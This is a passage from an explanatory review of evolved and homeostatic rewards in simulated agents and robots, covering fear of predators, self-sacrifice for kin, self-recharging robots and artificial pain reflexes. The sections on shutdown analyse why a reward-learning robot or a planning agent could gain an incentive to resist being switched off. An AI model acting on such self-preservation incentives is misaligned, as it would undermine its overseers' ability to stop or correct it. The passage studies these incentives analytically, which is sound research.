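When food grew back faster, predators multiplied and prey became scarcer, yet most prey evolved a positive weight for seeing predators. Extinctions were so common in this condition that the analysis included only 5 of the 13 runs, so this result describes only populations that lasted. When food was scarce, more prey evolved to avoid one another, which probably reduced competition for food.

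The last experiment replaced the predators with pitfalls that never moved. An agent that hit one lost 10 units of energy, as much as ten pieces of food provide. Two of the seven populations died out. In the other five, the agents evolved a positive weight for seeing pitfalls. In the run that Kanagawa and Doya examined closely, many agents died beside a pitfall. Food tended to build up around the pitfalls, so an agent drawn to them ate well. A well-fed agent could survive a collision, and some survived three or four.

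Selection made the sight of a pitfall rewarding because pitfalls were a good sign of food. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that fear depends on predators that hunt, kill and multiply. But the pitfalls differed from predators in all three ways and also had food around them, so the experiment can't show which difference prevented fear from evolving.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, call self-persistence, meaning survival for long enough to replicate, the terminal goal of a biological agent. They class the regulation of temperature, acidity and other internal conditions as instrumental goals that serve it. This is a reasonable description of what selection preserves, but the agents in these simulations value food, movement and the sight of other animals for their own sake, and their rewards include nothing for persisting.

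Hamidi and Deacon also point out that homeostatic theories rely on evolution to explain where set points and drives come from. They doubt that any single reward can capture what evolution produces, because a fatal limit acts as a constraint. Suppose an animal must keep its average daily risk of death at or below 5 percent, and foraging carries a 10 percent risk while staying home carries none. The animal can then forage on half of its days. Maximizing a single reward would normally lead it to forage every day or never, and at best would leave it indifferent between the two. This objection assumes a fixed limit on risk. If selection instead trades extra risk against extra offspring, a single reward can express that tradeoff.

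### When survival and reproduction conflict

An agent can help its lineage by risking its own life. In Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's world, an agent can reproduce once it has 60 units of energy, and reproducing uses 50. A parent that reproduces as soon as it can has 10 units left, enough for 33 moves.

In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) studied agents that can learn to avoid the energy loss from mating. The agents live among edible and poisonous plants and decide whether to mate. They inherit a decision tree, and learning adjusts how often they choose each action. The designers set the reward for each action to the energy it gains or loses. Mating takes a third of each parent's energy, so it usually brings the largest penalty of any action.

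In the harsher of two worlds, poison took away twice as much energy as food supplied. Populations that evolved without learning died out after about 1,000 steps. Learning kept agents alive longer, but they also learned not to mate, and the population had nearly disappeared after 15,000 steps. When Griffioen and colleagues gave mating a fixed reward regardless of how much energy it used, the populations survived. Even a fixed reward of zero was enough, because almost every other action except eating had a negative reward.

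The agents in these surviving populations lived largely by doing nothing to save energy, rather than by learning which plants were safe. In the milder world, where poison took away only as much energy as food supplied, populations without learning also survived, and they became better at avoiding poison. Learning had kept agents with poor inherited behavior alive, which weakened selection against them. Rewarding agents for their own energy therefore helped individuals survive but slowed the population's improvement, and without a reward for mating it caused the population to die out.

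*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) writes fitness directly into the reward. At each step, an agent receives the sum of its genetic similarity to every living agent, including itself. A genetically identical agent counts as 1 and an unrelated agent as 0. When the agent dies, it receives a final reward equal to the discounted sum of these similarities over all later steps.

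Suppose an agent belongs to a family of four identical members and γ is 0.9. If all four live on indefinitely, the agent's future is worth 40. If it dies and the other three live on, its final reward is 30, so it prefers to live. But if its death would allow the family to grow at once to five, its final reward is 50, so it prefers to die. The final reward is zero only if no relatives survive. The agent's own life has terminal value, but no more than the life of any identical relative.

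The trained agents learned to sacrifice themselves. They can reproduce until age 40 and live to 50 at most, and an agent that kills another takes half of its stored food. During training, agents first learned to stay alive and then to reproduce. Next they learned to recognize relatives and stop attacking them, and the average lifespan peaked. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce began to let younger relatives eat them. Lifespans shortened and the population grew. When Abrantes and colleagues prevented members of one family from attacking each other, that family shrank, confirming that cannibalism had helped it.

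These results come from runs with a slightly different reward, based on the food relatives collected, which gave faster feedback. The same four stages appeared with the exact reward, but progress was less steady.

Maximizing the expected number of gene copies can favor gambles that risk extinction. Suppose a family can take a gamble that triples its size half the time and wipes it out otherwise. Each gamble multiplies the family's expected size by 1.5, and ten in a row multiply it by about 58, but the chance of surviving all ten is 1 in 1,024. Abrantes and colleagues propose for future work a reward equal to the logarithm of the growth in copies from one step to the next. Extinction would then be infinitely bad, as certain death would be under Yoshida's log-survival reward, so the family would refuse the gamble.

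### Selection without a reward

*What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes work led by Aaron Walsman at Harvard's Kempner Institute, in which agents evolve without any reward. One of the simulated worlds has 1,024 by 1,024 squares and 10,000 agents, which need food and water to survive and reproduce. Each agent has a small neural network that stays the same throughout its life. The networks change only through random mutations when agents reproduce.

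In worlds where food and water were far apart, agents evolved to make long trips between the ocean and the land. This behavior evolved more reliably in agents with better senses, such as an internal compass. Better senses also affected whether agents evolved to fight over resources. Small worlds gave unpredictable results because a few unlucky events or harmful mutations could eliminate a useful behavior, whereas larger populations had time to recover.

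Survival has neither terminal nor instrumental value for these agents in the sense that applies to a reward learner, because they have no reward.

Evolution can also make an existing reward irrelevant. In *Breaching the Bottleneck*, Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) started with agents that used reinforcement learning to find a target on a flat surface. Each agent saw the target's position in a coordinate system rotated by an unknown angle, so it had to learn which way to move. Ordinary reinforcement learning took more than 3,000 attempts. Arnold and colleagues then let evolution add ways for the connections in the agents' networks to change in response to other information, such as how the target appeared to shift after a movement. The evolved agents learned about 300 times faster and no longer used the reward at all. The task did not involve survival, but the result suggests that an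 evolved agent's reward function may not reveal its goal, because the goal may be built into the way the agent learns.

### Threats with no precedent

Kanagawa and Doya cite Charles Darwin's observation that finches on the Galápagos Islands, which had evolved without predators, were not afraid of humans. In their own simulations, the predators and pitfalls were there from the first generation, so no lineage faced a new threat. Their reward formula still gives a fair idea of what would happen if one did.

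Suppose a person enters the simulated world and switches off any prey within reach. If the prey's sensors register the person as a predator, fearful prey will flee, but prey from the two runs in which most had a positive weight for predators will come closer. If the sensors register the person as another prey animal, sociable prey will approach. If they don't register the person at all, the prey's reward stays the same until the prey is switched off. Prey can't learn from being switched off, for the same reason that they can't learn from being eaten.

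An agent that could plan ahead might work out that it could no longer eat if it were switched off. It would then have the instrumental reason to resist shutdown that Omohundro described, even though none of its ancestors had encountered people. The simulated prey repeat whatever has earned them reward in the past, without planning in this way.

The reward that Abrantes and colleagues designed would respond to a new threat immediately, because it counts living relatives and falls when one of them dies, whatever the cause. But it requires a program that has access to the genes of every agent in the world and keeps counting an agent's relatives after the agent dies. Abrantes and colleagues accept that this is possible only in a simulation. They also argue that evolved rewards can never come to match fitness perfectly when many agents adapt at once, because each agent's behavior changes the conditions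 the others face.

Over many generations, switching agents off would act as a form of selection. If people switched off whichever agents were easiest to reach, agents that happened to keep away from people would leave more offspring, and an aversion to people could spread as the fear of large-mouthed predators did. Acceptance of switch-off could spread instead if people let only the agents that accepted it reproduce. As with the pitfalls, if people usually had food with them, agents might evolve to seek people out, even if many that did so were switched off.

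## Robots that recharge themselves

A simulated agent's energy is a number that the program lowers at every step, but a robot has a real battery and stops when it runs down. This is less final than the deaths of simulated prey, because somebody can carry the robot to a charger and restart it. But a robot that needs this help can't work alone for long. Since the late 1940s, engineers have been building machines that find their own chargers.

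### Walter's tortoises

W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, showed the press two small robots called Elmer and Elsie in December 1949. Holland explains in *The first biologically inspired robots* that Walter was testing the idea that a brain's complex behavior might come from rich connections between its parts rather than from a large number of parts. Each of his "tortoises" had the electronic equivalent of two nerve cells.

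One motor drove the tortoise's front wheel, and a second steered by swiveling that wheel continuously. A photoelectric cell turned with the wheel, so it always faced the direction of travel. Two vacuum tubes amplified the cell's signal, and each tube worked a relay that sent power to the motors. In the dark, the tortoise drove slowly in loops while the cell scanned the room. When the cell caught a moderate light, the second relay stopped the steering, and the tortoise drove toward the light at full speed. A very bright light also opened the first relay, which restarted the steering and turned the tortoise away.

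Walter used this last response for recharging. He built a hutch containing a charger and a 20-watt lamp bright enough to repel a tortoise with a fresh battery. As the battery ran down, the tubes amplified less, the first relay stopped responding to the lamp, and the tortoise drove into the hutch. The charger then held it there until the battery was full and the lamp repelled it again. The circuit had no reward and no battery gauge.

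Holland finds no record that the whole cycle ever worked. A newsreel shows Elsie heading straight for the hutch, but somebody had almost certainly disabled the steering for the shot. Walter expected most tortoises, if left alone, to "perish by the wayside" with empty batteries. The lamp eventually set the hutch on fire, and the replacement hutch never had a charger. According to *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), neither a restored tortoise nor later replicas have reproduced the effect, though fine adjustment of the relays and the right room lighting might make it possible. The same page quotes a 1951 article by K. H. Fletcher with a different explanation, in which a weak battery can no longer turn the steering motor, but both explanations attribute the tortoise's return to a weakness in its circuit.

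A robot from the early 1960s used an explicit rule instead. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Hopkins Beast* describes a machine from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory that wandered down the middle of white hallways, guided by sonar, until its batteries ran low. It then used photocells to look for black wall outlets and plugged itself in by feel.

### Work, search and refuel

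A robot has to decide when to stop working and recharge, as well as how to reach a charger. The zoologist David McFarland studied this decision with Tom Bösser and later with Emmet Spier. They described a self-sufficient robot as repeating a *basic cycle* of working, finding fuel and refueling. Yoshida recounts that McFarland and Bösser worked out what such a robot needs by comparing natural selection with a market economy. A robot that never ran out of power but did no useful work would fail in its market, just as an animal that survived without breeding would leave no descendants.

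McFarland had earlier worked with Richard Sibly on a theory in which animals behave in ways that minimize a penalty that depends on fitness. For a robot, this penalty must balance the work lost by leaving early to recharge against the risk of running flat. Suppose a robot searching for a charger has an even chance of finding one in each hour. With c hours of charge left, its chance of running flat is (1/2)ᶜ, and one more hour of work doubles that chance. If the robot's future is worth 100 hours of work, it should start searching with 6 hours of charge left, because working another hour would add 1.6 percentage points of risk, an expected loss of 1.6 hours of work for the one gained. If its future is worth only 10 hours, it should keep working until it has 3 hours left.

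The decision gets harder when the robot needs two things from different places, which Spier and McFarland called the *two-resource problem*. A robot that always attends to its larger deficit can fail. Suppose it needs charge and water from sources ten steps apart, and each step uses one unit of both. It arrives at the charger with 40 units of charge and 41 of water. After gaining 2 units of charge, it has less water than charge, so it leaves for the water. There it drinks 2 units and leaves again for the same reason. It runs out of water on its fifth crossing, whereas a robot that filled up at every stop could keep going indefinitely.

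The robot therefore needs some persistence, but it should also use a nearby supply before it needs one. A simple rule from the study of animal behavior multiplies each deficit by the strength of the cue that relief is available. The robot can then choose a charger within reach even when it has a somewhat larger need for water that is far away.

*Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration* (2022) addresses a similar problem with two groups of simulated neurons, one for each need, that inhibit each other. The stronger need suppresses the weaker one, which gives the agent some persistence. In one experiment, the agent needed warmth and water, and the warm area shrank away from the water over time. Across 50 runs, the agent's movements followed the shrinking area. But the stronger need can keep suppressing the other after the agent has satisfied it. The researchers therefore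 also tested a version that inhibited both groups each time the agent met a need, to reset the competition before the next decision.

*Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots* (Guerrero-Rosado, Amil and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to an artificial desert lizard with needs for warmth, energy, water, safety and mating. The lizard stayed closer to its set points and met its needs more evenly than an agent that could not sense its own internal state (an ability called interoception). The researchers also made a "cautious" version that put safety ahead of its other needs.

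### Drives with changing priorities

In these models, the designer fixes the priorities among needs. *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System* (Konidaris and Barto, 2006) describes a robot that adjusts these priorities during its lifetime. The system represents each goal as a drive, keeps the drives on comparable scales, and turns them into rewards for a reinforcement learner. Yoshida describes a simulated test in which the agent had to balance several nutrients, such as protein, fat and water.

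In *Hedonic Value*, Cos, Cañamero and colleagues summarize the design as giving a scarce resource a stronger drive than its deficit alone would produce. Suppose a robot uses one unit of charge and one of water per minute, with a charger 5 minutes away and water 40 minutes away. If it sets out for either resource when 30 units of it remain, it will always reach the charger, but it will run out of water 10 minutes before it gets there. Giving water a higher priority makes the robot set out for it earlier.

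Changing a robot's priorities during its life also changes its reward, so what it has learned about total reward can go out of date. The robot can avoid this by learning a separate estimate for each drive and combining them using its current priorities. Konidaris and Barto designed their rewards to work with methods that balance several reward functions.

Cos and colleagues tried a related approach on a simulated agent with three internal variables called nutrition, stamina and restlessness. The first two must stay within limits for the agent to keep operating. The value of a meal depends on how full the agent is and how easily it can find food. They found that how the agent converts its internal state into reward strongly affects its physiological stability and its ability to adapt to environments with different supplies.

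### The Cyber Rodents

Kenji Doya and Eiji Uchibe's Cyber Rodent project in Japan gave a colony of robots two tasks that all animals face, which Doya calls self-preservation and self-reproduction. The robots keep running by capturing battery packs from the floor, and they reproduce by exchanging "genes", the inherited settings of their control programs, over an infrared link. Each robot is 22 centimeters long and has a camera and motorized wheels.

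The designers reward the robots for achieving simple goals. MIT Technology Review's *i rodent* describes a robot that "doesn't expend energy to get a reward" and probably won't last long. Discounting alone can produce such a robot. Suppose a battery pack is 20 steps away, reaching it earns a reward of 1, and each step carries an effort penalty of 0.02. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, fetching the pack is worth 0.12. With γ at 0.9, it is worth −0.04, so the robot does better by sitting still until its battery dies. The reward has no term for a flat battery, so the robot's only incentive to recharge is the reward for reaching the pack, which it discounts too heavily.

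In *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, Elfwing and Doya (2014) studied how robots divide their time between foraging and mating. They used a simulated colony because hundreds of generations would take too long with real robots, and their earlier work had shown that behaviors carried over to the hardware. Groups of four robots shared an arena 2.5 meters square with between 4 and 16 energy sources. Each robot lived for 288 seconds and learned from scratch how to forage, mate and wait for a partner. Evolution tuned both the small network that chose between foraging and mating and the extra rewards that sped up learning.

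The experiment had no explicit fitness function. A robot could reproduce only by meeting a partner, and its chance of success at each mating rose in proportion to its stored energy. Foraging therefore improved its chances at each mating but left less time to find partners.

After 1,000 generations, the robots differed mainly in what they did when they could see both an energy source and the back of another robot. "Foragers" always went for the energy. "Trackers" followed the other robot until it turned around, if their own energy was above a threshold. Of 70 populations, 33 were mostly foragers, 28 were mostly trackers, and 9 were mixed. In the mixed population that Elfwing and Doya studied most closely, foragers spent 77.5 percent of their lives foraging and trackers 57.6 percent. The two types left equal numbers of offspring when about a quarter of the population were foragers.

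Foragers averaged 81 percent of their maximum energy when they mated, and trackers averaged 77 percent. Both stayed well above the level needed to keep running because stored energy improved their chances of reproducing. Like Singh and colleagues' thirsty agents, the robots learned to pursue a means to fitness as a goal in itself.

### Robots that overheat

A physical robot has essential variables besides charge. Yoshida's survey describes a robot built by Tetsuya Ogata and Shigeki Sugano that monitored signals such as motor temperature and battery level and learned to avoid undesirable ones. In 2024, Yoshida, Hoshinori Kanazawa and Yasuo Kuniyoshi used homeostatic reinforcement learning on a physical robot, aiming to produce several behaviors from a single reward for internal stability. Yoshida and colleagues cite this robot in their review as evidence that the approach is robust enough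 for real-world systems.

Training such a robot is difficult because some failures, such as overheating, can come minutes after the actions that cause them. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) loaded a four-legged Unitree A1 robot with 3 kilograms. Under an ordinary learned walking policy, its overheat protection stopped it after about 7 minutes. A typical learner might make 50 decisions a second and use a discount factor γ of 0.99. At those settings, a reward two seconds away counts for about 37 percent of its full value, and a shutdown seven minutes away counts for practically nothing. To prevent overheating, Qian and colleagues added motor temperatures to the policy's inputs and added rewards for keeping them within limits.

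Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, found a way to reward a robot immediately for gaits that will keep its motors cooler later. They fitted a thermal model to two runs of a Unitree Go2 robot. The model predicts the temperatures of all twelve leg motors with an average error below 1°C, even on other robots of the same type and with different loads, speeds and gaits. It also predicts the temperature at which each motor would settle if the robot kept walking the same way. This prediction changes within a single stride, and the reward favors gaits that lower the highest predicted temperatures.

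This policy never receives a temperature reading, so it walks the same way whether its motors are cold or nearly overheating. The designer's reward gave it immediate feedback in training on behavior that would eventually overheat the motors, so it learned to prevent heat from building up without any representation of shutdown.

### Lingering and stranding

A battery that lasts an hour poses the same problem of delay, and the choice of reward largely determines how the robot handles it. Suppose a delivery robot can spend five time steps away from its dock before its battery dies. Each delivery takes one step, the journey home takes two, and a full recharge takes eight. The robot can stay docked, make three deliveries on each trip and return to recharge, or make five deliveries and run out of power away from the dock. The table gives the total discounted reward for each plan at γ = 0.9.

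| Reward | Stay docked | Three deliveries, then return | Five deliveries, then stranded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraction of charge left, at every step | 10.0 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| −10 for running flat away from the dock | 0 | 0 | −6.6 |
| 1 per delivery | 0 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1 per delivery and −10 for running flat | 0 | 3.6 | −2.5 |

A robot rewarded for keeping its battery charged lingers at the dock. Keramati and Gutkin's drive-reduction reward would also keep it there if the set point were a full battery, because every trip would drain the battery below that level. A penalty for running flat gives the robot no reason to work, and any risk of getting stuck on the way back makes staying docked the best plan.

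With the delivery reward alone, the robot strands itself, because two extra deliveries now are worth more than the discounted deliveries it could make after recharging. If recharging took three steps instead of eight, returning would be worth 4.8 and the robot would come home. With a higher discount factor of γ = 0.99, it would come home even if recharging took eight steps, since returning is worth about 24 and stranding itself is worth about 5.

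Combining the delivery reward with a penalty works here if the penalty is the right size. A penalty above about 0.7 is enough to bring the robot home, but if the robot got stuck and ran flat on one trip in twenty, a penalty above about 83 would stop it from ever leaving the dock. Adding the delivery reward to the reward for charge is no easier to get right. The robot stays docked if a delivery earns less than about 1.5 and strands itself if a delivery earns more than about 6.2.

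A fixed rule avoids these calculations. If the robot always turns back with two units of charge left, it makes three deliveries and gets home, whatever the discount factor or charging time. But the threshold has to suit the distance to the dock. If the dock were one step farther away, the robot would run out of charge one step short. The rule also needs a second threshold for leaving the dock, or the robot will behave like the one that drank two units at a time. Walter's charger solved this by holding the tortoise until its battery was full.

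### Rules in working robots

Robots in everyday use mostly follow rules for charging. Household vacuum cleaners return to a dock when their batteries run low, and in 2025 the Chinese company UBTech demonstrated the Walker S2, a humanoid robot that changes its own battery. AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI* notes that robots already monitor their batteries, motor temperatures and wear, but the readings only trigger predefined responses. The research it describes would instead let the readings influence what a robot learns and how it decides.

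Rules suit this job because a manufacturer usually knows how much charge a robot needs to get back to its charger, and a customer can change a threshold without retraining anything. Learning is more useful when distances and workloads vary, or when the robot must balance charging against other needs.

Some social robots combine the two approaches. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* reviews designs in which the robot learns to keep its overall well-being high, but each drive affects its behavior only above an activation level. If that level is 5, a robot with an energy drive of 4 ignores a charger right beside it, while a robot with a drive of 6 considers both its need and the charger's presence. The threshold stops small needs from interrupting other activities, but it also stops the robot from topping up when a charger is close.

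### A blocked dock and an off switch

If something blocked the entrance to its hutch, Walter's tortoise would keep bumping and turning, because contact with an obstacle turned its two amplifiers into an oscillator that no longer responded to light. It might push a light object aside or work its way around a heavy one. Otherwise it would continue until its battery died. A person could stop it with a lever on its back, and the circuit could not detect or oppose this. Similarly, a robot with a fixed threshold keeps trying to dock unless its programmer has specified another action, and nothing in its program makes it resist being switched off.

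Suppose first that switching off a robot that learns from rewards ends all its further reward. The robot rewarded for charge would lose 10 if somebody switched it off at the dock, so it has a strong incentive to prevent this. If it has a full battery but is away from the dock and the dock is blocked, it has only 1.8 left to lose, and that falls toward zero as the battery drains. The robot that receives only a penalty for running flat, by contrast, has an incentive to switch itself off when it can't reach a charger, because that avoids the penalty.

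A blocked dock changes nothing for the robot rewarded only for deliveries, because it was going to run flat anyway. If it were switched off, it would lose the deliveries its battery could still power, up to 4.1 on a full charge. With both the delivery reward and the penalty, a robot cut off from its dock would do best to make four deliveries and have somebody switch it off before the fifth.

Konidaris and Barto's robot might become harder to manage if people often blocked its charger. Its design strengthens the drive for scarce resources, so making charge scarce would give charging a higher priority.

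The incentives disappear if switching the robot off only pauses the sum of rewards. *An End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Intelligent Agent Capable of Autonomous Exploration* suggests that when a real robot's battery runs low during training, the software should raise an alarm and stop training so that a person can connect the robot to a power supply. If training then resumes where it left off, the learning algorithm doesn't count the pause as time, and the robot loses no reward. But a robot trained this way would have no reason to learn the way to a charger, because somebody always plugs it in.

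## Artificial pain and damage avoidance in robots

A flat battery stops a robot without harming it, but a hard collision or a worn joint can disable it permanently. Animals limit this kind of damage through *nociception*, the detection of stimuli that injure the body or are about to. Nociception is only a signal, though it often leads to pain, which is a feeling. Many roboticists call the signal "pain", but Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026), in *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, distinguish the two for robots and work only on the signal.

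Even people can feel pain without moving to protect themselves. In an experiment that Babayeva and colleagues used as a model, volunteers received stimuli at one to four times their pain threshold. At the two lower levels, their arms did not measurably move. The IASP, an association of pain researchers, describes a similar result in which triggering the withdrawal reflex took more electric current than causing pain.

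The simplest way to use a damage signal is a reflex, a fixed movement that follows whenever the signal passes a threshold. It works on the first contact and requires no learning. A designer can instead subtract the signal from the reward, so that the robot learns to avoid damage. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, writes this as

r = r_task − λc

where c grows as quantities such as heat and actuator strain leave their preferred ranges, and λ sets how much that matters. The last option is a hard limit, which rules out any action whose damage signal is too high, whatever the action would earn.

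Suppose a robot can do a job quickly for a reward of 10 and a strain of 4, or gently for a reward of 6 and a strain of 1, and its score is the reward minus λ times the strain. It scores highest by working quickly if λ is below 1.33, by working gently if λ is between 1.33 and 6, and by standing still if λ is above 6. Candia-Rivera suggests that subtracting the penalty may stop success at the task from making up for severe internal damage. But if λ is 2 and the reward for working quickly is 100, the robot will still work quickly. A hard limit of 2 on strain would rule out working quickly, whatever the reward.

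### Four classes of robot pain

Kuehn and Haddadin (2016), in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, observed that engineers had put much more work into protecting people from robots than into protecting the robots. Their system simulates a skin 2 centimeters thick, with three layers of artificial nerve cells. Each cell fires a brief pulse when pressed, then has to recover before it can fire again. Deeper pressure sets off more cells.

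The pulses give the controller four measurements. Pressure determines how far the arm backs away, and the depth and speed of the contact determine how hard the motors push at the start. Repeated contacts make the arm stiffer. Pressure also determines the pain class:

| Pain class | Collision | Response |
|---|---|---|
| None | None, or soft contact | Hold position and continue the task |
| Light | Light | Retract smoothly, then return |
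| Moderate | Strong | Retract faster and farther, then return more slowly |
| Severe | Hard enough to risk damage | Abandon the task and go slack |

In the severe class, the motors only support the arm's weight and damp its movement, so anyone can push it aside. The arm does not resume work until a person intervenes.

Kuehn and Haddadin tested the reflexes on a KUKA robot arm with a BioTac sensor, an artificial fingertip, at its end. The sensor's pressure reading replaced the simulated pulses, and a person pressed the sensor with a finger to produce each response in the table. The researchers also added a reflex for heat. When the sensor touched a cup of boiling water, every joint moved by 5 degrees, and the arm waited 4 seconds before returning. The robot learns nothing from this, despite the word "teach" in the paper's title, and would touch the cup again if the cup were still there.

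A reflex that protects a robot can also make it push harder against a person. In Kuehn and Haddadin's simulations, repeated knocks raised the arm's stiffness from 5,000 newtons per meter to as much as 5,500. At the higher stiffness, a person holding the retreating arm 1 centimeter short of its target would have to resist 55 newtons instead of 50.

### Skins that react and skins that detect cuts

The BioTac covers only a fingertip, while Babayeva and colleagues covered a whole arm with ten air-filled pads. In factories, a robot normally stops when these pads detect any collision, but they made the arm withdraw and then resume its task. The arm does not react to a pressure rise of less than 6 hectopascals. Above that, two of the three reflexes they tested grow with pressure, reaching 35 percent of full strength at 12 hectopascals and full strength at 20. The controller reads the pads about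 25 times a second, so up to 40 milliseconds can pass before it registers a touch. For comparison, researchers in the human reflex study looked for responses between 50 and 150 milliseconds after the stimulus.

Fifteen people touched the arm and compared three reflexes. The first always moved the joints by the same amount, the second imitated human reflexes, and the third moved the touched pad directly away from the contact. Participants most often chose the first as feeling safest, probably because they could predict it. But in some postures, the first two could push the touched pad toward the person. Babayeva and colleagues conclude that actual safety should count for more than perceived safety.

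Other skins bypass the robot's central controller. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge’s Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) describes one that triggers a protective response to intense or persistent pressure. According to Slashdot's *Researchers Make 'Neuromorphic' Artificial Skin For Robots*, pressure produces pulses that accumulate until they pass a preset threshold, and the skin then signals the motors directly. In a demonstration, this made a robot arm move away. The doctoral thesis *Biomimetic Tactile Systems of Electronic Skin* reports that the skin can resolve forces of 10 millinewtons, about the weight of a one-gram object. The thesis also describes a separate skin that measures the direction of a force and responds in 127 milliseconds.

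The Hong Kong skin also sends an "all clear" signal every 75 to 150 seconds, as The Debrief's *Robots with Feelings* reports. If a patch stops sending it, the controller registers damage there, and a person can replace the patch, which attaches with magnets. A cut made just after a signal could go unnoticed for more than a minute, so the system is fast enough for arranging repairs but too slow to help the robot escape what is cutting it.

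Fukagawa and Matsumoto (2026), in *Bio-Inspired Internal Representations of Tactile Sensation, Pain, and Damage for Artificial Skin*, tried to detect injury from the pattern of touch. They trained a neural network on 300 recordings of ordinary contact with an intact skin. A sudden departure from the learned patterns counts as pain, and a lasting one counts as damage if the skin also registers pain. Each painful reading moves the pain threshold halfway toward its lowest setting, and it takes about 138 readings without pain to undo half of that change.

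The skin was only moderately good at telling cuts from touches. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.65, against 0.51 for a simple pressure threshold. It raised no false alarms in a test with light touches. With strong touches, it reported damage to intact skin in 72 of 340 readings, or 21 percent, although the paper's abstract reports no false alarms for strong contact either. A robot that stopped at each report would lose a lot of working time.

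Thresholds for different sensors are hard to compare. The prosthetic sensor in *A Bioinspired Perceptual Sensor for Spatiotemporal Decoding of Haptic and Pain Stimuli* starts to signal pain at 12.8 kilopascals, about 21 times the pressure that makes Babayeva's arm withdraw. But it measures the load on its surface, while the arm measures the change in air pressure inside a pad. The sensor Du, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in *High-Reliability Thermoreceptors with Minimal Temporal and Spatial Variations Through Photo-Induced Patterning Thermoelectrics* turns a temperature difference directly into a voltage, and a robotic hand's motors are triggered when the voltage gets too high.

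### Penalties for impact and effort

Reflexes act only after contact, whereas a penalty in the reward can teach a robot to make contact more gently or avoid it. The walking robot in *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) is penalized for mechanical work, for sudden changes in the force on its feet, and for knocking its thighs or calves against things. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) penalizes force on the feet to soften each step and lower the risk of hardware damage. In *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending* (2026), the penalty for hitting something with the body, head, hip or thigh is 8, which is 40 times the penalty of 0.2 for touching it with a calf.

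*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measured how a penalty for power use affects performance. With no penalty, the four-legged robot used 17.7 watts and missed its target speed by 7.9 percent. A penalty weight of 0.1 reduced power to 16.2 watts and raised the error to 8.3 percent. The heaviest penalty, a weight of 1, reduced power by 23 percent to 13.7 watts and raised the error to 9.2 percent. Power is only a rough guide to wear, and the speed error varied much more within each run than between penalties.

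A large enough penalty may make a robot stop moving altogether. According to *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a policy that learns from scratch often stops before the most difficult obstacles, including balance beams and stepping stones, because stopping avoids a fall. Lack of skill makes this more likely. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for crossing and loses 20 for falling. A skilled robot that falls 20 percent of the time gains 4 points on average by crossing. A beginner that falls 90 percent of the time loses 17 on average, so it learns to stay put before it has practiced enough to cross safely.

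Discounting can also keep a robot still. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), the robot receives its main reward at the end of the episode if it is at the target, and incurs larger penalties while walking than while standing. At γ = 0.99, setting off 100 steps later reduces the discounted penalties for the walk by 63 percent and leaves the final reward unchanged, as long as the robot still arrives in time. The researchers therefore added a small penalty for waiting far from the target.

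*Light-Loco-Parkour* treats falls more leniently. If the robot tilts more than 63 degrees from upright, the episode has a 1 percent chance of ending at each step, which gives the robot about 100 steps on average to recover its balance. The robot can also slow down to climb without penalty, as long as it keeps moving forward at roughly the commanded pace.

Designers can also let the weights change during training. The adaptive method in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) adjusted them as a simulated robot walked, and they rose and fell with its stride. The paper also found that a well-chosen fixed penalty could keep a robot within its limits throughout learning, but other fixed weightings it tested could not. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) suggests that successful walking robots took a lot of unreported trial and error, and proposes replacing hand-tuned reward terms with constraints.

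### Limits on wear

Some damage builds up too slowly to trigger a reflex. A robot can learn how quickly its joints wear only by wearing them down, and that damage is permanent. In *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, Maass (2026) studies simulated agents that have one body for life and can't retrain. Each activity produces a wear signal while the agent does it, and the agent chooses the most productive mix whose combined signal stays below a ceiling.

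The method depends on memory, because the agent treats an activity it has not tried as causing no wear. Suppose three jobs give rewards of 10, 8 and 5 and produce signals of 6, 5 and 1, and the ceiling on the signal is 3. An agent that does one job a day tries the first job, then the second, and then settles on the third, the only one below the ceiling. If it remembers only the previous day, it returns to the first job on day three and never tries the third.

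Maass first modeled the knees of 2,000 human floor layers. Those who worked at full effort without a wear signal worked until age 55.2 on average. Those with the signal worked until 56.2 if they remembered it for only a day, and until 59.6 if their memory of it lasted. The signal shortened no one's career, although 23 percent produced less over their lifetime. When Maass added a work rule that limited kneeling for everyone, the signal and memory shortened careers by a year on average.

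In the robot simulations, how much the signal helped depended on the kind of threat. A care robot that lifts patients stayed in certified service for 323 months with the signal and 51.5 months without it. Adding memory shortened its service by 34 months, because the robot could already tell from its motors how much wear each activity caused. A rover gained little from the signal because simple caution protected it almost as well. In a fleet of machines with hidden defects, a trained policy with both the signal and memory lost 15 percent of its machines, compared with 55 percent without the signal. But at the default training setting, the median loss was 38 percent even with both.

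Maass also proves that a signal that is too strong makes an agent overprotective. For example, suppose switching from heavy to light work cuts the daily chance of an accident from 3 percent to 1 percent, and an accident costs 100. Avoiding heavy work is then worth 2 a day. If an exaggerated signal makes the accident count as 500, the agent will give up as much as 10 a day to avoid heavy work. If heavy work earns 5 a day more than light work, the agent will choose light work and be 3 a day worse off.

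### What the signal protects

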